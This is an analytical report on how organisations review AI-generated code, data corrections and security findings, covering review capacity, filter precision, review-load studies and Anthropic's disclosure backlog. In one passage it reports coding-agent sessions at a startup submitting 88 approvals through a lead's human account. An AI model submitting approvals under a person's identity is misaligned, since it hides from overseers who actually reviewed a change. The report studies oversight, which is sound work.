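# Human review of AI-generated code and data: allocating scarce attention, running escalation queues, and reusing decisions as labels

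## How a review pipeline works

Human review of AI output means having a competent person check what an automated system produces, either before it takes effect or soon afterwards. The output may be a change to a program, a report of a suspected security flaw or a correction to a database record. Each output is an *item*, and an item that claims something is wrong, like the flaw report, is a *finding*. Programmers and clerks checked one another's work long before AI, but people seldom produced work much faster than others could check it. A coding agent (a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself) is not limited to a person's pace. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that the load per reviewer at one company roughly doubled as AI-written changes came to dominate.

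An organisation in this position puts stages between the generator and the person. Automated checks reject what is plainly broken, a *risk score* estimates how likely each remaining item is to be wrong, and a rule sends some items to a queue for a human decision. Sending an item to a person instead of letting the system decide is called *escalation*. The pipeline then acts on the decision and logs it. The design has to stay within the *review capacity*, the number of items that the available reviewers can review properly in a given time.

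### A code change

On most software teams, a change reaches the shared code through a pull request. GitHub, the code-hosting company, defines this in *About pull requests* as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work) into another. The pull request page shows the changed lines, the test results, the reviewers' comments and anything still blocking the merge. Engineers at Meta call a pull request a "diff" and merging "landing". *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how a diff written by an AI agent moves through every stage of the review pipeline.

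The agent takes a narrow task, such as removing dead code, from a runbook, a stored prompt with the instructions and constraints for one kind of change. It makes the change in a sandbox, runs verification steps and submits the diff. Fixed rules then exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law and any automated source that Meta has not vetted. They also require that the runbook's last 60 days show no production incidents, few reverts (changes that someone later undid), few human rejections and enough landed diffs to make the record meaningful. Two identical edits can therefore take different routes if one comes from a runbook with a bad history.

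A machine-learning model then scores the diff by how likely it is to cause a production incident. In one example setting that Adams and colleagues give, the model flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged diff is therefore about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the incident-causing diffs are not flagged. The *threshold* is the risk score above which the system escalates a diff. Meta lets the safest half of diffs continue for runbooks with a strong record, but only the safest fifth for other AI sources.

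A language model then reads the code in the remaining diffs. It checks each change for safe signals (formatting, added tests) and risk signals (logic errors, security holes), and it accepts a diff only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no risk signals. A diff that fails any layer goes to a person, so adding a layer can lengthen the human queue but never shorten it.

The reviewer reads the diff, comments on particular lines and lets the agent revise until the diff is ready to land or someone abandons it. Meta's review tool logs who did what and when. The log is used in the next round, since reverts and rejections count against the runbook for 60 days. Diffs that went through the automated route had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other diffs. Those figures are weak evidence for the automated reviewer, though, because the funnel had already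 filtered for the safest diffs.

Other organisations order the stages differently. On GitHub, a person steps in before some of the automated checks run. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that, by default, automated workflows do not run on the coding agent's changes until someone approves them, because a workflow may have access to secrets. In March 2026 GitHub let administrators turn off this requirement (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). If a repository requires approvals, the person who asked the agent for the change cannot give one, so a second reviewer must. Since September 2026 that reviewer can be an AI, though this option is off by default and administrators can restrict it to chosen file paths (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, GitHub, 2026).

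The share of changes merged without a human decision depends on the kind of change. In the agent pull requests that *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) examined, automation authorised 54 merges, or 0.07%. Spotify reports in *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* that it has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, the vast majority without a human decision. That count covers several years and includes simple changes made by scripts before Spotify had its AI agent.

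### A corrected record

A data pipeline has the same stages. For example, a company might use a model to maintain its supplier-payment records. An invoice arrives with a bank account number that differs from the one on record, and the model proposes to update the record. Ordinary code checks that the new number has a valid format, that the supplier exists and that no other supplier uses the account. The correction might get a high risk score because it redirects money, whereas a changed postcode would score low. If the score is above the threshold, the correction joins the queue; otherwise the system writes the new number straight to the database. A reviewer compares the invoice with the record, perhaps telephones the supplier, and then accepts the correction, rejects it or enters a third value. The next payment run uses the number in the record. The log keeps the old value, the proposed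 value, the score, the reviewer's name and the decision.

Banks have used a similar pipeline for years. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a payment-fraud process in which a model scores each transaction, business rules turn some scores into alerts, and specialists handle the alerts that the customer has not resolved. Alerts the specialists don't have time for are lost or go to a backlog. If the written rule escalates 500 cases but staff can handle only 300, which cases get reviewed also depends on how those 300 are selected.

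The two walk-throughs differ in what the automated checks can establish. Code comes with tests that exercise its behaviour, but no format check can show that an account belongs to the supplier, because the database doesn't contain that information. Code can also pass its tests and still do the wrong thing. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) ranks this as a more serious failure than producing nothing or producing code that fails the tests. Spotify had added a second language model that compared each change with the original instructions. This model vetoed about a quarter of sessions, and the agent then corrected itself half the time.

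In any domain, a reviewer needs more than a score. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, says every escalation should include a named owner, the evidence for the flag, the verdicts the owner can give, what is on hold, and the event that releases it. Without these, a flag is only a notification, which can go unread or leave work suspended indefinitely.

### Outcomes and rates

An item is either wrong or fine, and the filter either flags it or lets it through, which gives four cases. If the filter flags a wrong item and the reviewer recognises the error, the result is an *error caught*. A flag on a fine item is a *false alarm*. A fine item that goes through unflagged is a *correct pass*. A wrong item that gets through uncorrected is an *escaped error*, which can happen because the filter didn't flag it or because a reviewer approved it.

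The *base rate* is the share of all items that are wrong before any sorting (for findings, the share that are real). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag. A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of the wrong items they see that they recognise as wrong, and it varies with the kind of error. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of payment fraud, assumes that analysts stop 85% of the account takeovers they see but only 55% of the scams in which a fraudster talks the victim into paying. Nobody measured these rates, but the direction of the difference is plausible because a takeover leaves traces in the device data, whereas the victim of a scam authorises the payment.

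In this report, "false-alarm rate" means the share of *fine* items that the filter flags. People often read it as the share of flags that are false, which is usually much larger.

Suppose a system produces 10,000 items and 1% of them are wrong. A filter flags 90% of the wrong items and 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Fine | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
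| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged items contain errors, a precision of about 15%, although the filter judged 95% of the fine items correctly. At ten minutes an item, the queue takes 97.5 hours to review, and 82.5 of those hours go to items with nothing wrong. If reviewers recognise 80% of the errors in the queue, they catch 72. The filter failed to flag 10 of the 28 errors that escape, and reviewers missed the other 18.

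The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form, which *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies to flags of every kind:

odds that a flagged item is wrong = (share of errors flagged ÷ false-alarm rate) × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate))

Here the odds that a flag is correct are (0.90 ÷ 0.05) × (0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 18 × 1/99, or about 0.18, which is again a precision of 15%. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by 18, but those odds start at only 1 to 99. Flagging every error instead of 90% of them would raise precision only to about 17%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 27%, and the rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of all flags to be right. The number of false alarms also grows with volume. Jarmak points out that a false-alarm rate of 1% yields 10,000 false alarms over a million harmless actions.

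The formula also implies that the filter's precision falls when a team upgrades to a better model. If only 0.5% of items are wrong after the upgrade and the filter stays the same, the number of errors halves, but the queue shrinks only from 585 items to about 543, and precision drops to 8%. Reviewers would see fewer real errors per hour and might conclude that the filter had broken. For the same reason, one team's precision figure does not carry over to another team with a different base rate. With 10% of items wrong, this filter would reach 67% precision.

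Other fields met the problem earlier. Stefan Axelsson described it for computer intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers there are still unclear about how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. Programmers mostly ignore the warnings from static-analysis tools, which scan source code for suspicious patterns without running it. *Understanding Static Code Warnings* (2019) reports that, across earlier research, 35% to 91% of warnings were ones nobody would act on. *Actionable Warning Is Not Enough* (2025) collected 1,889 warnings that developers did act on and 39,052 false alarms, but many of the 1,889 were not real bugs either. Fraud teams also have alert backlogs. Social media companies let AI remove clear violations and send ambiguous posts to tens of thousands of reviewers, as *Scheduling in Queueing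 Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) describes. Meta's queues rank posts by predicted views, severity and review time, according to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), and *QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) treats running such a system as a queueing theory problem. Unlike these fields, a company with its own coding agent can limit how much work arrives for review. Meta caps how many diffs a runbook may generate in a day, whereas a bank cannot ask its customers to make fewer payments.

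### Review before, after and by sample

A required approval *blocks* a change, meaning the change has no effect until a person accepts it. This is known in the literature on oversight as having a human in the loop. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026) contrasts it with having a human on the loop, who monitors the system and steps in when needed. Blocking gives the best protection, but every delay in the queue delays the work.

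Review *after the fact* removes the wait, but errors can take effect before the review. Meta uses it for some diffs written by people. If the automated checks pass, the author lands the diff immediately and a colleague reviews it later. For diffs from its AI agents, Meta uses an intermediate form in which an approved diff lands after a set delay, during which a person can reject it. No one is required to look at the diff in that time, so the delay only helps if someone chooses to.

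Which form is tolerable depends mostly on whether the action is reversible. Engineers can revert a bad refactoring in minutes but may be unable to recover money sent to the wrong account. An action often becomes irreversible later than it seems to. For example, a reviewer who checks a new bank account number after the database write but before the payment run can still prevent the loss. Jarmak describes the opposite case, in which an agent keeps working while its escalation is pending, and the rejection arrives after other steps have built on the change.

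*Sampling* is used to measure how many errors the filter misses. In a *random audit*, a person reviews items drawn at random from those that would otherwise go unreviewed. The audit itself catches almost no errors, because 100 random unflagged items in the table above would contain an average of 0.1 errors. But reviewing only flagged items shows how many flags are false, not what the filter missed, so Jarmak wants human verdicts on both flagged and unflagged items.

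### The running example

From here on, the calculations use the supplier-payment company as an example. I invented all its numbers and did not model them on a real firm.

The calculations below use fictitious numbers for the supplier-payment company. Its model proposes 2,000 corrections a day, and 60 of them are wrong, a base rate of 3%. The risk score sorts all 2,000 corrections into four groups.

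| Group | Corrections a day | Share wrong | Wrong corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| B | 160 | 10% | 16 |
| C | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| D | 1,000 | 0.8% | 8 |
| All | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |

Four reviewers each spend five hours a day on the queue at ten minutes an item, which makes 120 reviews, or 6% of the day's corrections. Reviewing every correction would take 333 hours a day, the work of 67 reviewers. A review costs $15, and an error that gets through costs $2,000. With no review at all, errors would cost the company $120,000 a day. Reviewers catch 80% of the errors they see. If the four reviewers picked their 120 items at random, they would see 3.6 errors on an average day and catch about 2.9 of them, so how many errors they catch depends mostly on which items they open.

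For simplicity, the example assumes that every escaped error does the same harm and that no reviewer rejects a correct correction. It also assumes that the scores have perfect *calibration*, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 10% of items scored 10% are wrong. Meta's percentile score only ranks diffs from safer to riskier, so it can't be read as a probability of error. Most importantly, the table gives the true number of errors in every group. A real company that reviewed only groups A and B couldn't directly observe the 24 errors in C and D.

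## Measuring review load in software teams

At the supplier-payment company, 500 corrections arrive each day for every reviewer, and a reviewer has time for 30. A software team has to work out the same two numbers from its pull requests. Code platforms log when someone opened a change, who approved it and when it merged, but not how long anyone spent reading it. A team that suspects its reviewers are overloaded should start with five measures: items arriving per reviewer, minutes per review, waiting time, the share of changes that merge without human review, and how often someone later reverts or fixes a merged change.

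### Five measures and how each can mislead

Items per reviewer is the number of pull requests opened in a month divided by the number of people who review them. It counts a one-line fix the same as a rewrite, which matters because AI changes the mix of pull request sizes. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) covers 391 Java repositories, where the median agent-supported pull request changed 93 lines of Java and the median human-written one changed 52. The measure also counts someone who approves one change a month the same as someone who reviews every day. A few very busy people can pull the mean well above the typical load, so the median load across reviewers is safer. The count should include pull requests that never merged, because people may have spent time on those too.

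The time each review takes determines how many a reviewer can do in a day. The gap between a reviewer's first comment and their approval is a poor measure of that time because it includes lunch and other work. Direct timing has also become harder. METR (2026), a nonprofit research organisation, considers its own measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who run several AI agents at once. Developers' own estimates can be wrong too. In an earlier METR trial that Quartz (2026) recounts, developers using AI believed they had finished 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. The most practical method is probably to observe a small sample of reviews from start to finish.

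A drop in average review time is ambiguous, even when the average is accurate. Suppose the supplier-payment reviewers cut their time per item from ten minutes to five, and so complete 240 reviews a day instead of 120. If reading faster lowers their detection rate from 80% to 40%, they catch the same number of errors in randomly chosen items as before, about 2.9 a day, although their capacity appears to have doubled.

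Waiting time should be measured as two intervals. The first runs from when the author opens the pull request to the first response from another person. Counting bots as reviewers can make this wait seem to last only seconds. The second interval runs from that first human response to the merge. A long first interval suggests that nobody is free to review, and a long second one suggests that the review itself or the rework is slow.

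Published comparisons disagree on whether AI shortens or lengthens waits. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, agent-supported pull requests merged after a median of 0.6 hours, against 9.7 hours for human-written ones. But ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that LinearB, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, found that agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. These findings can both be true because the samples differ. In at least half of the first study's Java repositories, three or fewer people opened pull requests, so many authors could probably merge their own work, while LinearB's 2.7 million pull requests came from 253 organisations. Time to merge also excludes pull requests that never merged. In LinearB's best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' pull requests merged within 30 days,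 compared with 92% of people's. In the weaker organisations, only 37% of agents' pull requests did.

Teams can shorten a review queue by sending fewer changes to it, so they should consider waiting times alongside the share of changes that merge without human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found review activity on 71% of agent-written pull requests, but only AI reviewers took part in 58% of those. People therefore visibly took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests. They may have read others without commenting, which makes the share merged without human review hard to establish.

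An approval from a human account can also overstate how much a person read. At the fintech startup in *Who Approved This?* (2026), once the approval rule applied to every account, coding-agent sessions submitted 88 of the 360 approvals through the lead's account. One engineer there described three steps behind what the platform stored as one approval: an agent read the change, the engineer checked the agent's findings against real artifacts, and the engineer decided. Someone who works this way can easily miss what the agent overlooked. The same engineer once approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid, but both merged without the fix.

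Even a genuine human review may not be independent. If the person who asked an agent for a change also reviews it, nobody else is likely to notice a mistake in the request. A small project may not have a second person who can review the change.

Reverts and later fixes come closest to measuring harm, but a revert happens only if someone notices the damage, traces it to a change and chooses to undo that change rather than repair it with a new one. The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. If a team's monthly pull requests rise from 1,000 to 3,000 and its reverts from 20 to 45, the rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, although the team now has more than twice as many bad changes to deal with. Counts of later fixes can overstate harm, because developers with AI open more pull requests of every kind, including fixes for old faults.

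Surveys cost less than these methods. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* cites a GitLab survey of 1,528 professionals, in which 85% believed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. However, GitLab sells software for reviewing and validating code. Respondents also report impressions, not measured workloads, and people who struggle with reviews may be more likely to respond. A manager can use survey answers to decide where to look, but not to work out how many reviewer hours are missing.

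### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed record of these measures over time comes from a mid-sized business-software company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its gains are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

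| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The first row is a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of it came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose use did not change in the same months. This is a difference-in-differences design, called "staggered" because developers started at different times. The main estimate is that AI produced a 1.46-fold increase at the usage level of April 2026, and company-wide trends account for the rest. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and under one stricter method the effect of adoption was not statistically significant.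 The cause makes little difference to reviewers, who faced all the additional pull requests either way.

Total volume grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61. This is evidence against the idea that developers met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. It also means that the number of pull requests understates how much more reviewers had to read.

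Reviewers handled most of the added load by approving pull requests without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. A silent approval can follow careful reading, but with twice the load and larger changes, reviewers would have needed far more time to read everything as carefully as before.

The company's overall waiting time fell in early 2026 because more pull requests merged without a commented human review, which is slower. The 90th percentile of the time from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merge, which only the slowest tenth of pull requests exceeded, had peaked near 66 hours before it fell. For pull requests with a commented human review, it peaked near 114 hours and stayed around 73, above the 63 hours from before the volume rose. The overall figure alone could therefore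 give the false impression that reviewers had caught up.

Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. They drew 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision. Other workplaces show larger differences. LeadDev reports that at a large unnamed technology company, AI-generated changes led to 1.92 times as many blocking review threads, which are discussions that must be resolved before the change can merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. A team therefore can't rely on another team's figure for the extra time an AI-written change takes.

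### What steady revert rates can show

Hao He and colleagues describe the company's merge and revert rates as stable, which is a little generous for merges, because the share of pull requests that failed to merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, but pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8, so reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After an AI-labelled change merged, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also more likely, by nearly the same margin, to open a new feature, so these developers were busier in general rather than with repairs in particular.

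Suppose that errors are spread evenly over pull requests and that a human review catches 80% of the errors in a pull request, the rate at the supplier-payment company. Reducing human review from 89% to 68% of pull requests would then raise the share of errors that escape review from 29% to 46%, an increase of more than half. If only reviews with a written comment catch errors, the share would rise from 69% to 83%, an increase of about a fifth. The revert rate did not rise by either amount.

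One explanation is that quality did not decline. AI reviewers may have caught errors in changes that people no longer reviewed, the AI may have made fewer errors than developers do, or the company may have let mainly safe changes skip human review. Human review may also never have caught many errors, in which case reducing it would have done little harm.

The other explanation is that the damage exists but does not show yet. Reverts miss undiscovered defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The steepest rise in AI-written changes came after November 2025, so most of that code was less than six months old when the data ended. Fewer people had read it, so fewer may be able to trace a later failure to its source. Hao He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and their data cannot support a stronger conclusion. To decide between the explanations, the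 company would have to track production incidents for longer and have people review a random sample of the changes that skipped human review.

### From more code to finished software

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University examined whether a higher review load came with more finished software at more than 700 companies. Their data come from Jellyfish, a platform that measures engineering teams' work, and cover over 700,000 employees and 300 million events, such as commits and pull requests, between 2021 and March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that they also used a difference-in-differences design, comparing companies that adopted AI tools at different dates. After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which companies completed issues and epics, the tickets that track tasks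 and whole features, did not change significantly.

Review changed more than volume did. The average time from submission to merge rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled, comments per pull request rose by 35%, and the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. (TechRadar's opening summary gives 49% for comments, but its own text and other press accounts give 35%.)

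Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment, so the number of reviewers rose by about 14% while pull requests rose by 23%. By this rough calculation, each reviewer had only 8% more pull requests, far less than the doubling at the company in the previous study. A team that tracked only items per reviewer would hardly have noticed a problem while its waiting times grew by half.

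Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote 23% of review comments by March 2026. If the 35% increase in comments per pull request includes comments by agents, and agents had written none before, comments by people rose by only about 4% per pull request. More comments on a pull request therefore don't prove that people did more work.

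Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from AI tools remains at each stage of production. They matched GitHub developers who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from the same week one year earlier, then compared the two groups' later activity. The data cover more than 100,000 developers. For all AI tools combined, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases (packaged versions of the software) by 30%. Press reports also quote increases of 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests and 20% in releases. These do not conflict with the combined figures because they cover only agents that work alongside a developer in real time.

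To explain the shrinkage, they use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution expresses how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. If the two inputs have equal weight, which is an assumption for illustration, the model gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

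With code and effort both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output to 1.21, and unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. This illustrates the weak-link argument that, past a certain point, nearly all further growth has to come from human effort.

However, the model covers human effort at every later stage, not just review. Releases also vary in size, so developers may be putting more changes into each one. The study covers public repositories and app marketplaces, not companies' internal software. In the four marketplaces, the number of new apps broadly rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not, so some of the limit may lie with users rather than developers.

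### Is review the bottleneck?

Review is strictly the bottleneck if adding review capacity, with nothing else changed, would produce more finished software. None of the three studies varied review capacity on its own, so the evidence is indirect. Writing code became faster and delays at review grew, as one would expect if review were the bottleneck. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering at Anthropic for its coding agent Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team any more and that verification, code review and security now do instead, according to O'Reilly. The company with the doubling target reached it while letting a growing share of changes skip human review, which is also what one would expect if human review had been the limit.

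Longer waits alone cannot explain flat output, though. If every pull request takes three and a half days longer but still merges, features arrive later, but after the initial delay just as many arrive each month. Something else must explain why pull requests rose by 23% while completed features stayed level. Features may need more pull requests than before, rework may absorb the increase, fewer pull requests may merge, or the extra code may be for work that isn't recorded in tickets. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers send back nearly twice the share of pull requests, which supports the rework explanation. If rework is the cause, better code from the agents would help more than additional reviewers. Infobae notes that Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI code improves.

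Other stages may also hold releases back. O'Reilly lists product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance and release processes as the limits on shipping, and faster coding adds to the work waiting at each. Delay may also explain part of the gap. Quartz points out that code written today may ship weeks or months later and that autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025.

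Chen and Stratton's finding of no statistically significant gain does not rule out a gain too small for their data to detect. Nicholas Arcolano is head of research at Jellyfish, the company that supplied their data. In *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, he finds that the companies that use AI most spend 25% less effort per epic than those that use it least. But companies that adopt AI heavily may have been more efficient to begin with. Chen and Stratton reduce this problem by comparing companies before and after adoption, so their result deserves more weight.

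A team can test whether review limits its releases by adding reviewer hours in randomly chosen repositories for a few months and checking whether they ship more releases than the others. If merges increase but releases do not, the work is waiting at some step after review, and hiring more reviewers would only move the queue there.

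## From AI-found security flaw to patch: where the work waits

Few software companies publish enough about their pipelines to show where work piles up, but security research is better documented. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. It publishes how many findings have reached each stage between discovery and repair. The projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers, are responsible for the repairs.

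### The stages and their counts

Anthropic (2026) keeps the counts on a public dashboard. They start with *candidates*, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability Claude has found, before anyone checks it. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw. If the firm concludes the flaw is real, it rates the severity as low, medium, high or critical and writes a report for the maintainer.

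The report is private so that the maintainer can release a patch before attackers learn of the flaw. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, points out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public. "Patched" means the maintainer has released a fix, not that users have installed it.

Anthropic sends some findings straight to the maintainer without having an outside firm check them, and these may include false positives. In May, Anthropic (2026) labelled all such reports as made at the maintainers' request. The November label omits those words, and Anthropic now describes a request as only one of the circumstances in which it reports directly.

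| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 (8% of candidates) | 6,376 (17%) |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8% of reviewed) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after a firm's review | 467 (27% of valid) | 1,862 (31%) |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainer | 1,451 (91% of reported) | 3,635 (71%) |
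| Patched | 97 (6% of reported) | 629 (12%) |

Of the 5,087 reported findings, 63% never went through a firm, so they are not counted among the 6,009 valid ones. The patched count also includes flaws whose maintainers never replied to the report. Of all candidates, 13% have reached a maintainer and 1.7% have a recorded patch. About three quarters have gone to neither a firm nor a maintainer. Nobody outside Anthropic has judged these yet, so they don't count as failures.

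### Which stage moved

Subtracting the findings that have left a stage from those that entered it gives the number still waiting there.

| Waiting for | 22 May | 2 November | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm's review or a direct report | 19,990 | 28,365 | 1.4-fold |
| A report, after a firm judged the finding valid | 1,259 | 4,147 | 3.3-fold |
| A patch, after the report | 1,499 | 4,458 | 3.0-fold |

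These figures are approximate. The calculation assumes that no finding took both routes, and some valid findings need no report because someone else has already reported the bug.

Review sped up. The firms had reviewed 1,900 findings by 22 May and reviewed another 4,476 over the next 23 weeks, which doubled the reviewed share of candidates. But Claude produced about 91 new candidates a day during those weeks, while the firms' reviews and the direct reports together covered about 40. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) estimated that Anthropic would need 2.4 years to work through the backlog at its early pace. That estimate assumed that no new candidates would arrive, but at the rates from May to November the backlog would keep growing.

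Maintainers also fell further behind, as Anthropic's count of reported findings grew by about 21 a day and its count of patches by about 3. Anthropic still calls human triage (checking and sorting the findings) the rate-limiting step, which fits the large number of findings awaiting review. However, the backlogs after review tripled, while the backlog before it grew by 40%. If Anthropic only hired more firms to triage findings, many of the additional valid ones would probably wait to be reported or patched.

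Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90 days that the company's policy allowed before publication, some maintainers patched flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day period now explains much less. By 2 November, all 1,596 findings reported by 22 May were more than five months old, yet Anthropic knew of only 629 patches in total. Even if all of those patches were for these early findings, about 60% of the findings would still have no known patch. Unannounced patches and duplicate reports make the true share uncertain, but they would have to be very common to explain the gap.

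Anthropic also said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs reported to them. An average of completed repairs leaves out the bugs still waiting, so two weeks is probably too low an estimate for a newly reported bug.

Repairs can go faster when the organisation that finds a flaw also owns the code. Anthropic says that companies used its Claude Security product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. It attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the flaws may have been easier to fix. Still, much of the open-source delay seems to come from coordination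 and maintainers' limited time, more than from the difficulty of writing a patch.

### What the 94% covers

Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the firm confirms that the bug is real. That includes duplicates, which someone has already reported, and "won't fix" findings, which the maintainer is unlikely to address. A maintainer may leave a real flaw unfixed because it lies outside the project's threat model (the attacks the project aims to resist) or sits in code that rarely runs. Anthropic includes these findings because it relies on the firms for this count and learns only later what the maintainer will do. It calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

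The valid share also applies only to the findings that firms reviewed, which were mostly ones Claude had rated as high or critical. In May, 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates, or 27%, had one of those ratings. Reviewers had by then assessed 1,752 of these, while the firms' total for all severities was 1,900, so roughly nine in ten reviewed findings were rated high or critical. (The nine-in-ten figure is approximate because Anthropic assessed a few of the 1,752 itself.) The firms had reviewed perhaps 1% of the nearly 17,000 candidates rated medium or low.

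Reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of the 1,752 findings they checked as both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic nevertheless applied that rate to all 6,202 findings, which gave an estimate of nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. The reviewed and unreviewed findings belong to the same severity group, but the estimate is accurate only if the 4,450 unreviewed findings also resemble the reviewed ones in other ways. Reviewing a random sample of them would help show whether they do. If Anthropic sent the clearest cases to the firms first, the true number is lower.

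The rise in the valid share from 90.8% to 94.2% has the same ambiguity. About 96% of the findings that firms reviewed after May were valid. Claude may have become more accurate, or Anthropic may have become better at choosing which candidates to send.

Between the October and November updates, Anthropic lowered its counts of all reported findings, direct reports and acknowledged reports. It had discovered that many reported findings duplicated others of its own, so it removed them from the counts, along with some findings it had withdrawn. The new totals are a better measure of distinct flaws, but they reflect maintainers' work less accurately because maintainers had already received the duplicate reports. The count of reports that had passed through a firm did not fall. Perhaps the firms had caught most duplicates before reporting them, or new reports may have offset the removals.

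### VulnCheck's criticisms

Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first and so has a commercial interest in the claim that raw findings need better sorting. But others can check his counts against Anthropic's public ledger, a list of the findings it has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders verify later that Anthropic has not altered the details. Anthropic reveals the affected project and the type of bug once the disclosure window closes.

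In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 2,736 entries in the ledger, out of 26,153 candidates at the time. Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicate. Garrity argued that having more withdrawals and duplicates than fixes cast doubt on the valid share, then 91.4%.

This argument is weak. Few entries are marked as fixed mainly because patches take time, so that number is a poor basis for judging false positives. Anthropic also withdraws entries for reasons other than error, such as when a finding duplicates a known issue or an edit to its details creates a new hash. Even if all 247 withdrawn entries had been false positives, they would make up 9% of the ledger, close to the 8.6% implied by a 91.4% valid rate.

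Garrity's complaint about mismatched totals has more substance. The dashboard showed 421 patched findings when the ledger had only 202 marked as fixed. Anthropic says it lists a flaw's public identifiers only after the disclosure window closes and the assigning authority has published them, so its totals can exceed what outsiders can see. That doesn't explain why its separate list of CVE numbers (identifiers in the public vulnerability catalogue) had 70 entries while Garrity counted 82 in the main ledger. He also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In those cases, any time a firm spent on the finding added little security.

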